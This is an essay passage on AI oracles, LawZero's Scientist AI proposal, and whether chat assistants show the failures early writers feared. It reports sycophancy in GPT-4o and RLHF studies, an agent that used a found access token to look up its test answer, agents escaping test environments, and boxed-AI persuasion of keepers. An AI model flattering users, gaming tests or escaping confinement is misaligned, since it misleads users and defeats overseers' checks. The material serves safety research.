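The argument that training on prediction does not reward a model for affecting the world stops applying once developers score outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and a high score makes it more likely to write the words that received that score, including words that scored well because of their effects. The essay by janus left open how this would change a simulator.

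Sometimes the answer is very little. Developers can subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model's probabilities. If they train for the highest score minus this penalty, the ideal result gives a text x a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its probability under the base model, r(x) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a reply that scores two points more than another gains a factor of about seven. The outcome still resembles a base model that has read a strong hint, and Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as another way to condition a predictor. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 485 million. A reply that the base model considered a million times less likely would now win easily, and the score has taken over from the prediction. Whether a trained model is still a simulator is therefore a matter of degree, and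 it depends on settings that companies rarely publish.

Marks and colleagues lay out a range of possibilities for what a chat-trained model has become. At one end, the network is like an operating system, and every goal belongs to a character that runs on it. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. A middle possibility is a network with a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers train such a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a liar. Or it might switch, when the Olympics come up, from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character's denial would be honest, so a search for a dishonest character would find none, even though the user is still misled.

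The evidence is better at ruling out the extreme views than at deciding among the others. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with technical code from a programmer's notebook file in which those words might have appeared, rather than a poem. If the chat persona were hiding an alien with stable goals, one might expect some sign of it here, but the model behaved like a text predictor.

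Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers wrote a message in a user's voice that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. A pure predictor would have no reason to favour either outcome. Either the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, or the network has acquired some preferences of its own, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

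Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any character to borrow from. Programs that started from random numbers became superhuman at chess and Go with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse their characters instead, because a good portrayal of a helpful person already earns most of the reward, and training tends to adapt what is there before it builds something new. Their impression, which they did not back with measurements, is that their account was no worse a guide during 2025, when companies greatly increased this kind of training. They say it might fail when models are trained for work that no human character has ever done, such as reading raw genetic data or running hundreds of factories at once.

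## The case that a real non-agentic AI has not yet been tried

In 2011, people imagined an oracle as an AI that would work out whether statements are true. Language models are trained to predict text and to please raters, and neither goal rewards them for working out what is true. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, therefore considers them a poor test of the oracle idea and thinks nobody has yet built an AI that would test it.

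In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces models' unwanted goals to both stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals of their own, and are then trained on the judgments of raters, who often approve of flattery. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025, blames the role of assistant itself. It argues that an ideal assistant aims to please, so developers train models to please, and the likely effect of an answer on its reader starts to shape the answer.

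This is a good reason not to treat chat assistants as a test of oracles, but a weaker reason to dismiss base models, because their training doesn't reward effects on readers either. Base models test half of Bengio's proposal, which is learning from fixed data with no reward for consequences. The untested half is training a model to estimate what is true instead of what someone would write.

### A model of the world that only answers

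*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data it has seen, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. The paper proposes using Scientist AI to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely.

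They argue that designing experiments requires only predictions, not an agent. Suppose one theory of a disease implies that 80% of patients will respond to a drug and a rival theory implies 20%. A trial of that drug would help distinguish the theories, whereas a trial for which both predict 50% would not. A scientist could therefore choose between the trials using a system that only reports these probabilities.

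They also claim that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers scaled them up.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes three ingredients of agency: the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. Each comes in degrees, and LawZero wants to limit the first two while raising the third.

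Such a system would be f, the function in Karnofsky's 2011 formula that predicts the result of each possible action. Since 2025, LawZero has been trying to specify the training of f in enough detail that people can debate it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest specification, a process with three stages. Software first sorts the training data, training then produces a model called the Predictor, and a scaffold selects which of the Predictor's answers to release.

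### Facts and records of who said what

The sorting stage, called contextualization, divides the data into two kinds of record. Factual records hold direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward is recorded as a true statement about what the society's website said in 2025. The Predictor separately estimates whether the Earth does accelerate upward, and it should put the probability close to zero because the claim conflicts with so much other evidence.

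Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that states its product is safe. Some invented figures show what the sorting is for. Suppose that 80% of such products are safe, that 95% of the makers of safe products call them safe, and that 90% of the makers of unsafe products do so too. After the company's statement, the probability that the product is safe is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94, or about 81%.

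The statement barely changes the estimate, because companies say this whether or not it is true. Suppose the product then fails an independent inspection, which 5% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones fail. The probability that it is safe drops to about 26%. A base model continuing the company's brochure would still write that the product is safe, because companies say so in their brochures.

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

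P(y | x, D),

where D is the sorted data. This is the probability that a reasoner would reach by starting from a broad range of possible theories, favouring the simpler ones, and reweighting each theory by how well it explains D. For the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, LawZero's example output is 0.05. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest if it depends only on the starting assumptions, the data and the kind of model, and on nothing that the answer might bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

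Most claims that people care about will never appear as factual records, so the Predictor needs another way to learn about them. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is that someone asserted a claim, its proposals must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns each proposal a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the proposals help explain the data. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can account for thousands of remarks in many languages, so a model that represents the fact is simpler than one that memorises the remarks. When someone asks a hard question, the system can average its answer over several sets of proposals and show them as its reasoning.

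The argument that truth is the simplest explanation of what people say is plausible for chemistry. It is less plausible where many people repeat the same mistake for the same reason, because a shared myth can also explain thousands of remarks. The July paper lists this step among its assumptions and recommends testing it.

### Training that ignores the effects of an answer

LawZero explains the other half of the design with a football example. A Brazilian player who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor whose answers influence events could also make its own forecasts come true, and it would learn to do so if training rewarded forecasts for coming true after release.

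LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, which must never reward or penalise a model for what its answers cause. The rule covers the score, the weight updates, and the choice among saved versions of the model, so developers may not favour a version because its answers led to something good. They may ask the Predictor what would happen if it gave a certain answer, and correct it if its reply departs from what the data support. They may also add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a future model, but may not use them to influence the current one.

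The rule is strict enough that a company would break it by releasing two versions to the public and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out better, which most developers would regard as ordinary quality control.

A formal version of the rule relies on symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past alone and keeps every probability in the starting assumptions the same, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin identically. The July paper illustrates this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that the predictor publishes for the number going up becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could then steer the number to +10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. But the rules stay the same if up and down are swapped, so a predictor that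 respects the symmetry must pull towards −10 exactly as hard as towards +10, which rules out steering to either.

The protection is incomplete because the symmetry still permits a predictor that always pulls the number back to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection also weakens when a situation has fewer symmetries, as most real ones do. Bengio and colleagues accept that outsiders would find it hard to check the formal property from a model's behavior. Developers would have to build it into the training code, where an auditor could at least look for it.

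### An election forecast, with and without release

In an invented example, a user asks for the probability that a candidate called Ortiz will win an election in three weeks. Her chance is 60% if the system publishes nothing. But some undecided voters like to back a winner, so if the system publishes a forecast q, her chance becomes 0.35 + 0.5q.

If the system publishes 60%, her chance rises to 65% and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 65%, her chance becomes 67.5%. The only forecast that stays true after release is 70%, the solution of q = 0.35 + 0.5q. In the July design, the scaffold searches for this value by querying the Predictor for her chance of winning given that the system publishes q, and choosing a q that matches the reply.

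The scaffold then checks for harm. Suppose the system's designers have listed "an AI forecast changes who wins an election" as a harmful event. The Predictor estimates its probability twice. If the system stays silent, other companies' forecasts might still swing the result, and the estimate is 1%. If the system publishes 70%, the estimate is 11%, because Ortiz would now win in about ten cases out of a hundred that she would otherwise have lost. The guardrail compares the two on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

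ln(0.11 / 0.89) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −2.09 + 4.60 = about 2.5.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system withholds the forecast and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". If the same user asks an hour after the polls close, publishing the forecast can no longer change any votes, so the difference between the two estimates of harm is zero and the user gets an answer of 60%.

Log-odds measure relative risk, so the same threshold would block an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 60%. The first answer would be released only if both figures fell below a floor set by the designers. Designers would probably need a different threshold for each kind of harm.

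Withholding an answer can also reveal information. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. But if the system gives low numbers for recipes that fail, a poisoner can infer that a recipe that gets no number is more likely to work. The July paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and says that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

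The 2025 paper suggested a simpler remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no influence. For Ortiz the answer would be 60%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read the answer. Several forecasts can also be self-fulfilling at once, and picking one of them is an act. In Heitzig's example, an oracle could tell a founder that her start-up has a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success and be right whichever it chose. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick by a published rule, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by reporting a range. For Ortiz that would be 60% to 70%, from her chance if nobody publishes a forecast to the forecast that stays true when published, provided voters respond to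 ranges regularly enough.

### What the safety theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated the harm of dangerous answers could cause the guardrail to let them through. The theorem in the July paper is about the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit chosen by the designers. The comparison is with a system that never answers anything. The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

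the probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how far they are from the honest target, as measured by the training score. Each band has some fraction of dangerous Predictors, with each Predictor weighted by its chance of being the random starting point for training. R is the largest such fraction in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

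The proof takes only a few lines, because if the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. The only hard part is showing that C and R are small.

The argument for R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. One example is a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users who started out healthy, it might have to approve a harmful reply at 100 critical moments for each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

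The errors of a trained network are not independent, as the source of the example acknowledges. A model that misreads one common expression of despair will misread it in every conversation where it appears, so a single flaw could produce thousands of the 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had a flaw broad enough to cover most of them, R would be nearer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. The theorem would still hold but would no longer be reassuring. An appendix to the July paper discusses this weakness in general terms and notes that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score hardly penalises.

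For C, the argument rests on consequence-invariance. Training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something training rewards. This is a reasonable expectation, and the absence of such a signal is the clearest difference from reinforcement learning on outcomes, where one may well exist.

Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could search among models with similar scores, and finding many dangerous ones would prove that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. Sampling from the bands that matter is also hard, because a randomly initialised network almost never scores as well as a trained one. A simpler result in the same paper does not depend on the assumption about C. If training gets close enough to the honest target, the system is as safe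 as an honest predictor behind the same guardrail, whatever happened during training.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, agents built on top of the Predictor, malicious inputs, or groups of Predictors that interact. Safety is also relative to what the data support, so even an ideal Predictor would miss a danger that the data give no hint of. Someone also has to specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a specification able to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They require less of their own specification because only the guardrail uses it.

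### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published a design and a safety argument, but no trained Predictor. The July paper gives requirements for the sorting stage but no algorithm that meets them. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate unsorted text. LawZero would therefore have to pre-train a new model on sorted data, although according to the paper, experiments on a converted language model could provide some evidence.

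The proposed tests are fairly concrete. One is to ask about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. Another is to check whether an answer holds up under paraphrase and translation, and a third is to search for dangerous models among those with similar training scores. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presented these as experiments still to be done.

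The experiment featured on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often locate the disturbance perfectly. This matters for safety because a model might use such signs to tell that it is in training.

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 it announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, Be Giant's favourable November 2026 account of the project. Until then, the claim that a true oracle hasn't been tried is correct, so nobody knows whether one would work. Bengio is nonetheless confident, and told 80,000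 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

### Objections and replies

A system that only estimates probabilities might lose to competitors that search the web, run code and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues answer that the whole system can do these things even though the Predictor can't. Ordinary code can run the searches and feed the results back as evidence. If part of the system learns which searches to make, its training must define success as a better prediction, not a better outcome in the world.

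That reply works for research and forecasting, where better predictions are the product, but it is less convincing for software engineering or office work. K2-Horizon became a competent agent by imitating demonstrations and being rewarded for results, and the Predictor's training rules out both. The July paper argues that a good Predictor could estimate the next word of any text, so in principle it could presumably also predict an expert's next move. A scaffold that queried the Predictor for that move and carried it out would again be an imitation agent, though people could read its instructions.

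Another doubt about competition concerns the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail for an untrusted agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter weaker than the AI it protects cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. The paper notes that Bengio and colleagues had already accepted that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it watches. It then questions the need for the untrusted agent if Scientist AI is that capable and costs about as much to run.

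One answer is that a Predictor only assesses actions, so a company that wants work done still needs an agent to propose them. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a vital service or open a new security hole, and fixed rules then determine whether to install it. They treat the Predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on access, independent checks and human approval, so it need not catch every problem. This is a sensible way to run an agent, but the safety claim is much weaker than "safe by design", and the company has to pay for two powerful models instead of one.

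A more basic objection is that the whole design depends on the sorting stage, and nobody has shown that sorting can be done for trillions of words. Bengio and colleagues reply that the sorter needs to recognise only measurements, program outputs and proofs as fact, and can treat everything else as a record of what someone said. If it wrongly files a fact as a claim, the Predictor loses some information but does not absorb a falsehood. They would handle the remaining errors with quality checks and by having the Predictor give less confident answers.

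Being cautious about what counts as a factual record gives the Predictor less direct practice at judging facts. The paper acknowledges this problem, since almost all text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of people saying things. Its solution is the Explainer, which makes the Predictor estimate the truth of claims in every field. It is not yet clear where the line between factual records and claims would fall. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, though it is not a direct measurement, a program's output or a proof. Elsewhere the paper says that scientific theories should enter as claims. Somebody would have to settle thousands of cases like this, and the decisions would influence the Predictor's estimates of what is true.

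Tallinn's old objection that a trivial program can turn an oracle into an agent applies to the Predictor too. The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the proposal doesn't think through the consequences of its own success, and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues do not deny that people could convert the Predictor, but they reply that the resulting agent's goal would be written in code that an auditor can read, and that a guardrail would check its actions. They also warn that their safety argument would no longer cover the Predictor if it were trained on the results of its own actions.

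An agent with a readable goal is better than one whose goals are hidden in its weights, but people can write bad goals, as the broom in Soares's story showed. The Predictor would forecast the flood in the workshop, but the guardrail would block the action only if somebody had listed flooding as a harm. The guardrail also wouldn't help if the model's owner removed it. Bengio and colleagues therefore have an answer to models becoming agents by accident, but preventing people from deliberately turning a model into an agent still depends on whoever controls access to it.

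### Choosing tools by law

Since a technical design cannot stop people from building agents, some who favour capable tools want governments to stop them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, set out such a plan in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge support from the institute, among other organisations.

Aguirre would allow AI to be strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would forbid high levels of all three together. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could be superhuman under this rule because it does one thing and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chat assistant could know about almost everything as long as a person decides what to do with its answers. An AI that could do nearly any job at an expert's level without supervision would have all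 three properties, so he would keep developers from building it. He argues that society would still get most of what it wants from AI through powerful tools that people control.

The rule takes into account that agency comes in degrees, and it does not require proof that a system has no hidden goals. Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to police, though, because a developer could sell a general and highly intelligent model as a tool and let customers turn it into an agent. Aguirre therefore also wants legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments can check by monitoring chips and data centres, and stricter liability for developers whose systems come close to combining all three properties. Limits on computing power would hold down intelligence and generality, so they would also restrict very capable tools, including a large enough Scientist AI.

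Bengio and colleagues made a milder appeal in 2025. They invoked the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a risk is severe and its probability unknown, and hoped to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to invest in non-agentic AI. Neither they nor Aguirre relies on tools outcompeting agents in the market. Aguirre's plan requires the main AI powers to agree on a limit and enforce it, because a country that kept to tools while its rivals built agents would face the same pressure as a firm in that position.

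## Did the feared oracle failures appear in chat assistants?

Bengio is right that chat assistants are a poor test of an oracle trained only to estimate what is true, because their makers also trained them to please. But they are the only general question-answering machines that many people have used, and the early writers described fairly specifically how such machines would go wrong.

Researchers at Oxford described many of the feared failures. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky gave a grim example in his reply to Karnofsky. These writers and others feared that an oracle would manipulate the people it answered, or make forecasts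 that came true only because people had heard them. It might also give answers that nobody could check, seize computers to answer better, serve someone with terrible aims, or talk its keepers into letting it out.

### The patient who was told he would die

In Yudkowsky's example, adapted from a LessWrong commenter, a man asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle replies that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The man believes it and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

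The oracle in this story chooses its answer by predicting what each possible answer would cause and scoring the results with a rule that leaves something out. It has no malice toward the patient. Yudkowsky then varied the rule. An oracle scored on how good the outcome is, by its own definition of good, might tell the patient something false to get him to do what it thinks best. An oracle scored on the patient's happiness would have an incentive to persuade him to take drugs.

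Yudkowsky gave that last version a single sentence, but it is the closest to what developers later did. They scored chat assistants partly on whether people liked the reply, not on whether patients recovered. Bostrom had seen that an oracle that accepts open-ended questions would need a way to rank true answers by how informative or appropriate they are. For chat assistants, human ratings became a large part of that measure.

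### Answers that please

Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later admitted that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

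The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

The company missed the fault partly because its user trial measured approval, which the model had learned to win. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. The small number of users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released it.

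*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. Developers usually ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. They then train the assistant to score well with the reward model, while a penalty of strength β keeps it near its starting point. In the ideal result, scoring one point higher than another reply multiplies a reply's probability relative to the other's by e^(1/β).

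Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is probably Sydney. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the mistake, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to about 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and 93% with β at 0.25. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.5 would raise that to only 7%. Flattery therefore grows most on questions where the starting model was unsure.

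The size of the effect depends on how often reward models favour agreement. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

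Across the whole set of prompts, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning endorsed users' mistakes more often than the version without it. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the raters' preferences. A rater may like a reply that sounds supportive, or may share the user's misconception and mark a correction as an error.

Bostrom had a different cause in mind. He worried that an oracle might slant its answers to promote a hidden agenda, which would push everyone in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic model pushes each user in the direction that user already leans. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour agreement with people on opposite sides of the same dispute. Researchers can therefore test for the difference by asking a model the same question several times, each time as a user with a different opinion.

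The difference also affects which remedies would work. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only if they all agreed, reasoning that they would not share a hidden agenda. This check would do little about sycophancy, because models from competing companies learn from similar human preferences and can all flatter a user in the same way.

### What flattery does to people

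People who ask for advice about their own lives rarely make a factual mistake that a model could correct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often models endorse something the user has done or plans to do. The 11 models they tested, from seven developers, did this 49% more often than people. When given statements about harmful acts, such as a plan to forge a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

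They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the readers sided with the writer in 0% of cases by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, which is the rate at which they disagreed with one online community.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested whether this affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and the others talked to a non-sycophantic one.

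| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed source | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Increase in feeling "in the right" after sycophantic replies | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| Decrease in willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% | 21% | 10% |

Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either result, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the model again. In the study's 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, they rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher. These replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view.

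These are intentions people stated after a single exchange, and the effect was smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. Schwardmann (2026), however, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision and found that, on average, it moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most predictions in a survey of experts. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more considerations on the user's side and using flattering language, but its advice was informative enough to outweigh this.

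Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a frank one, whereas Schwardmann measured whether advice moved people from their starting positions. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Schwardmann also found that more sycophantic advice moved people less, so both studies suggest that flattery influences decisions. Unlike Cheng's participants, Schwardmann's did not prefer a more sycophantic model, perhaps because someone defending their own conduct in a quarrel has more to gain from agreement than someone working through a decision in an experiment.

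### Forecasts that make themselves true

The patient's death is also a self-fulfilling forecast, and a little arithmetic shows why an oracle that maximised accuracy might choose it. Take the −log p penalty from the training of language models. Suppose the oracle could tell the patient that he has a 60% chance of recovery, and that 60% of patients who hear this do recover. Its average penalty is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67.

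Suppose it could instead tell him that he is 99.999% certain to die, and that 99.999% of patients who hear this do die. The average penalty falls to about 0.0001. Both forecasts give probabilities that match the actual frequencies, but the second scores far better. Hubinger and colleagues warned about this incentive to favour predictable outcomes.

There is no well-documented case of a chat assistant choosing a forecast in order to make it true, and companies' training methods give little reason to expect one. A base model learns from text that is already written, so its predictions can't change that text, and raters usually score an assistant's reply long before anyone can check its forecast. Rewarding published forecasts for coming true would create an incentive to influence the outcome, which is why LawZero's training rule forbids it.

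Answers can change what they describe even without any such incentive. Suppose a million travellers ask for a quiet beach near Lisbon and a popular assistant gives most of them the same name. The beach was quiet when the model learned about it, but it will not stay quiet. The findings on quarrels suggest that something similar could happen in personal relationships. If an assistant agrees that a friend is being unreasonable, the user may decide not to apologise, and the friendship may end. The user would probably take that as proof that the assistant was right. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

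### Answers nobody can check

Yudkowsky expected people to lose the ability to check an oracle's answers once it far surpassed them, as with a DNA sequence for curing cancer that no human could evaluate. With chat assistants, people had this problem much earlier, in ordinary conversations. Someone who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit usually does not know the law, so they would struggle to spot a mistake in the reply. Advice about a quarrel has no agreed answer to check against. In one of the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

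In other fields the problem is smaller than Yudkowsky's example suggests. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof line by line, even if nobody understands how the model arrived at it. Whether people can check an answer therefore depends as much on its subject as on the intelligence of the system that produced it. Developers can also use these checks as rewards in training. Such a reward favours a wrong answer only if the check is flawed, whereas a reward model trained on people's preferences will favour some wrong answers even if it predicts those preferences perfectly.

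### Grabbing resources in order to answer

Marvin Minsky once suggested that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Tallinn raised much the same worry on his 2011 call with Karnofsky. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later added that an oracle would also have a reason to control which questions people ask it, presumably so that it gets easy ones.

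Chat assistants have not shown this failure. A model that only writes replies cannot acquire a computer, and the company that runs it decides how much computing power each answer gets. Training also does not reward replies for bringing the model more resources.

The nearest case involves an agent. The K2-Horizon model used an access token it had found to look up the solution to its test. This was a very small-scale version of what the early writers described, since the model took something it had not been given in order to get an answer right. But the system could run commands, and its training included rewards for finished tasks. An oracle with the same goal and no access to software could not have done it.

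### Boxes and public release

Many early proposals for an oracle also involved a "box". The system would run on an isolated computer, a few keepers would ask it narrow technical questions, and it would have little or no other contact with the world. Critics thought the keepers were the weak point. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a prisoner whose masters thought a million times more slowly could, over the years, offer them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Yudkowsky tested the idea in role-playing games, playing the AI while a volunteer played its keeper, and he talked some of the volunteers into letting him out.

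A tool with no wish to escape could cause the same trouble. *Tools versus agents*, an early LessWrong post, considers what might happen if someone asked a tool to rank plans for reaching a goal. One of the highest-ranked plans might be to hack the tool out of its restrictions, because an AI that was free to act could achieve most goals more easily.

Companies never put the question to the test, because they released the models themselves. ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day, and within a few months OpenAI had given it access to web pages and a way to run code. The contrast with a box is almost complete:

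| | Oracle in a box | Public chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A few keepers | Hundreds of millions of people |
| What they ask | Narrow technical questions | Anything |
| What comes back | Short or restricted answers | Free text, which people can paste anywhere |
| Connection to the internet | None | Often built in |

Russell wrote in 2019 that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly restricted answers. Companies have done nearly the opposite. This does not show that the critics were wrong about human guards, since they had in mind a machine far more intelligent than its guards, and the models of 2022 were too weak for confinement to seem worth the trouble. But the early papers on confinement were mostly about whether it would work, and contained little about whether anyone would use it.

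Developers confine their models during some tests, but this confinement can fail, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Those agents could run code, so they had ways to escape other than conversation.

### Misuse by the person asking

*Superintelligence 15*, a 2014 summary of the chapter for an online reading group, also describes Bostrom's warning that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended. This prediction has held up best in both symptom and cause. A chat assistant that explains things well can explain them to a swindler, even if the assistant has no flaws. By 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The sycophantic update passed those tests because it mainly endangered people with no bad intentions.

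One member of the reading group concluded from Bostrom's warning that an oracle's builders had a reason to give it some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command, because an oracle in the hands of a dictator would be a disaster. Developers have since trained chat assistants to refuse many requests. This makes them harder to misuse, but they no longer answer every question as accurately as they can. People or other software would have to keep a pure oracle from the wrong users.

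### Failures missing from the list

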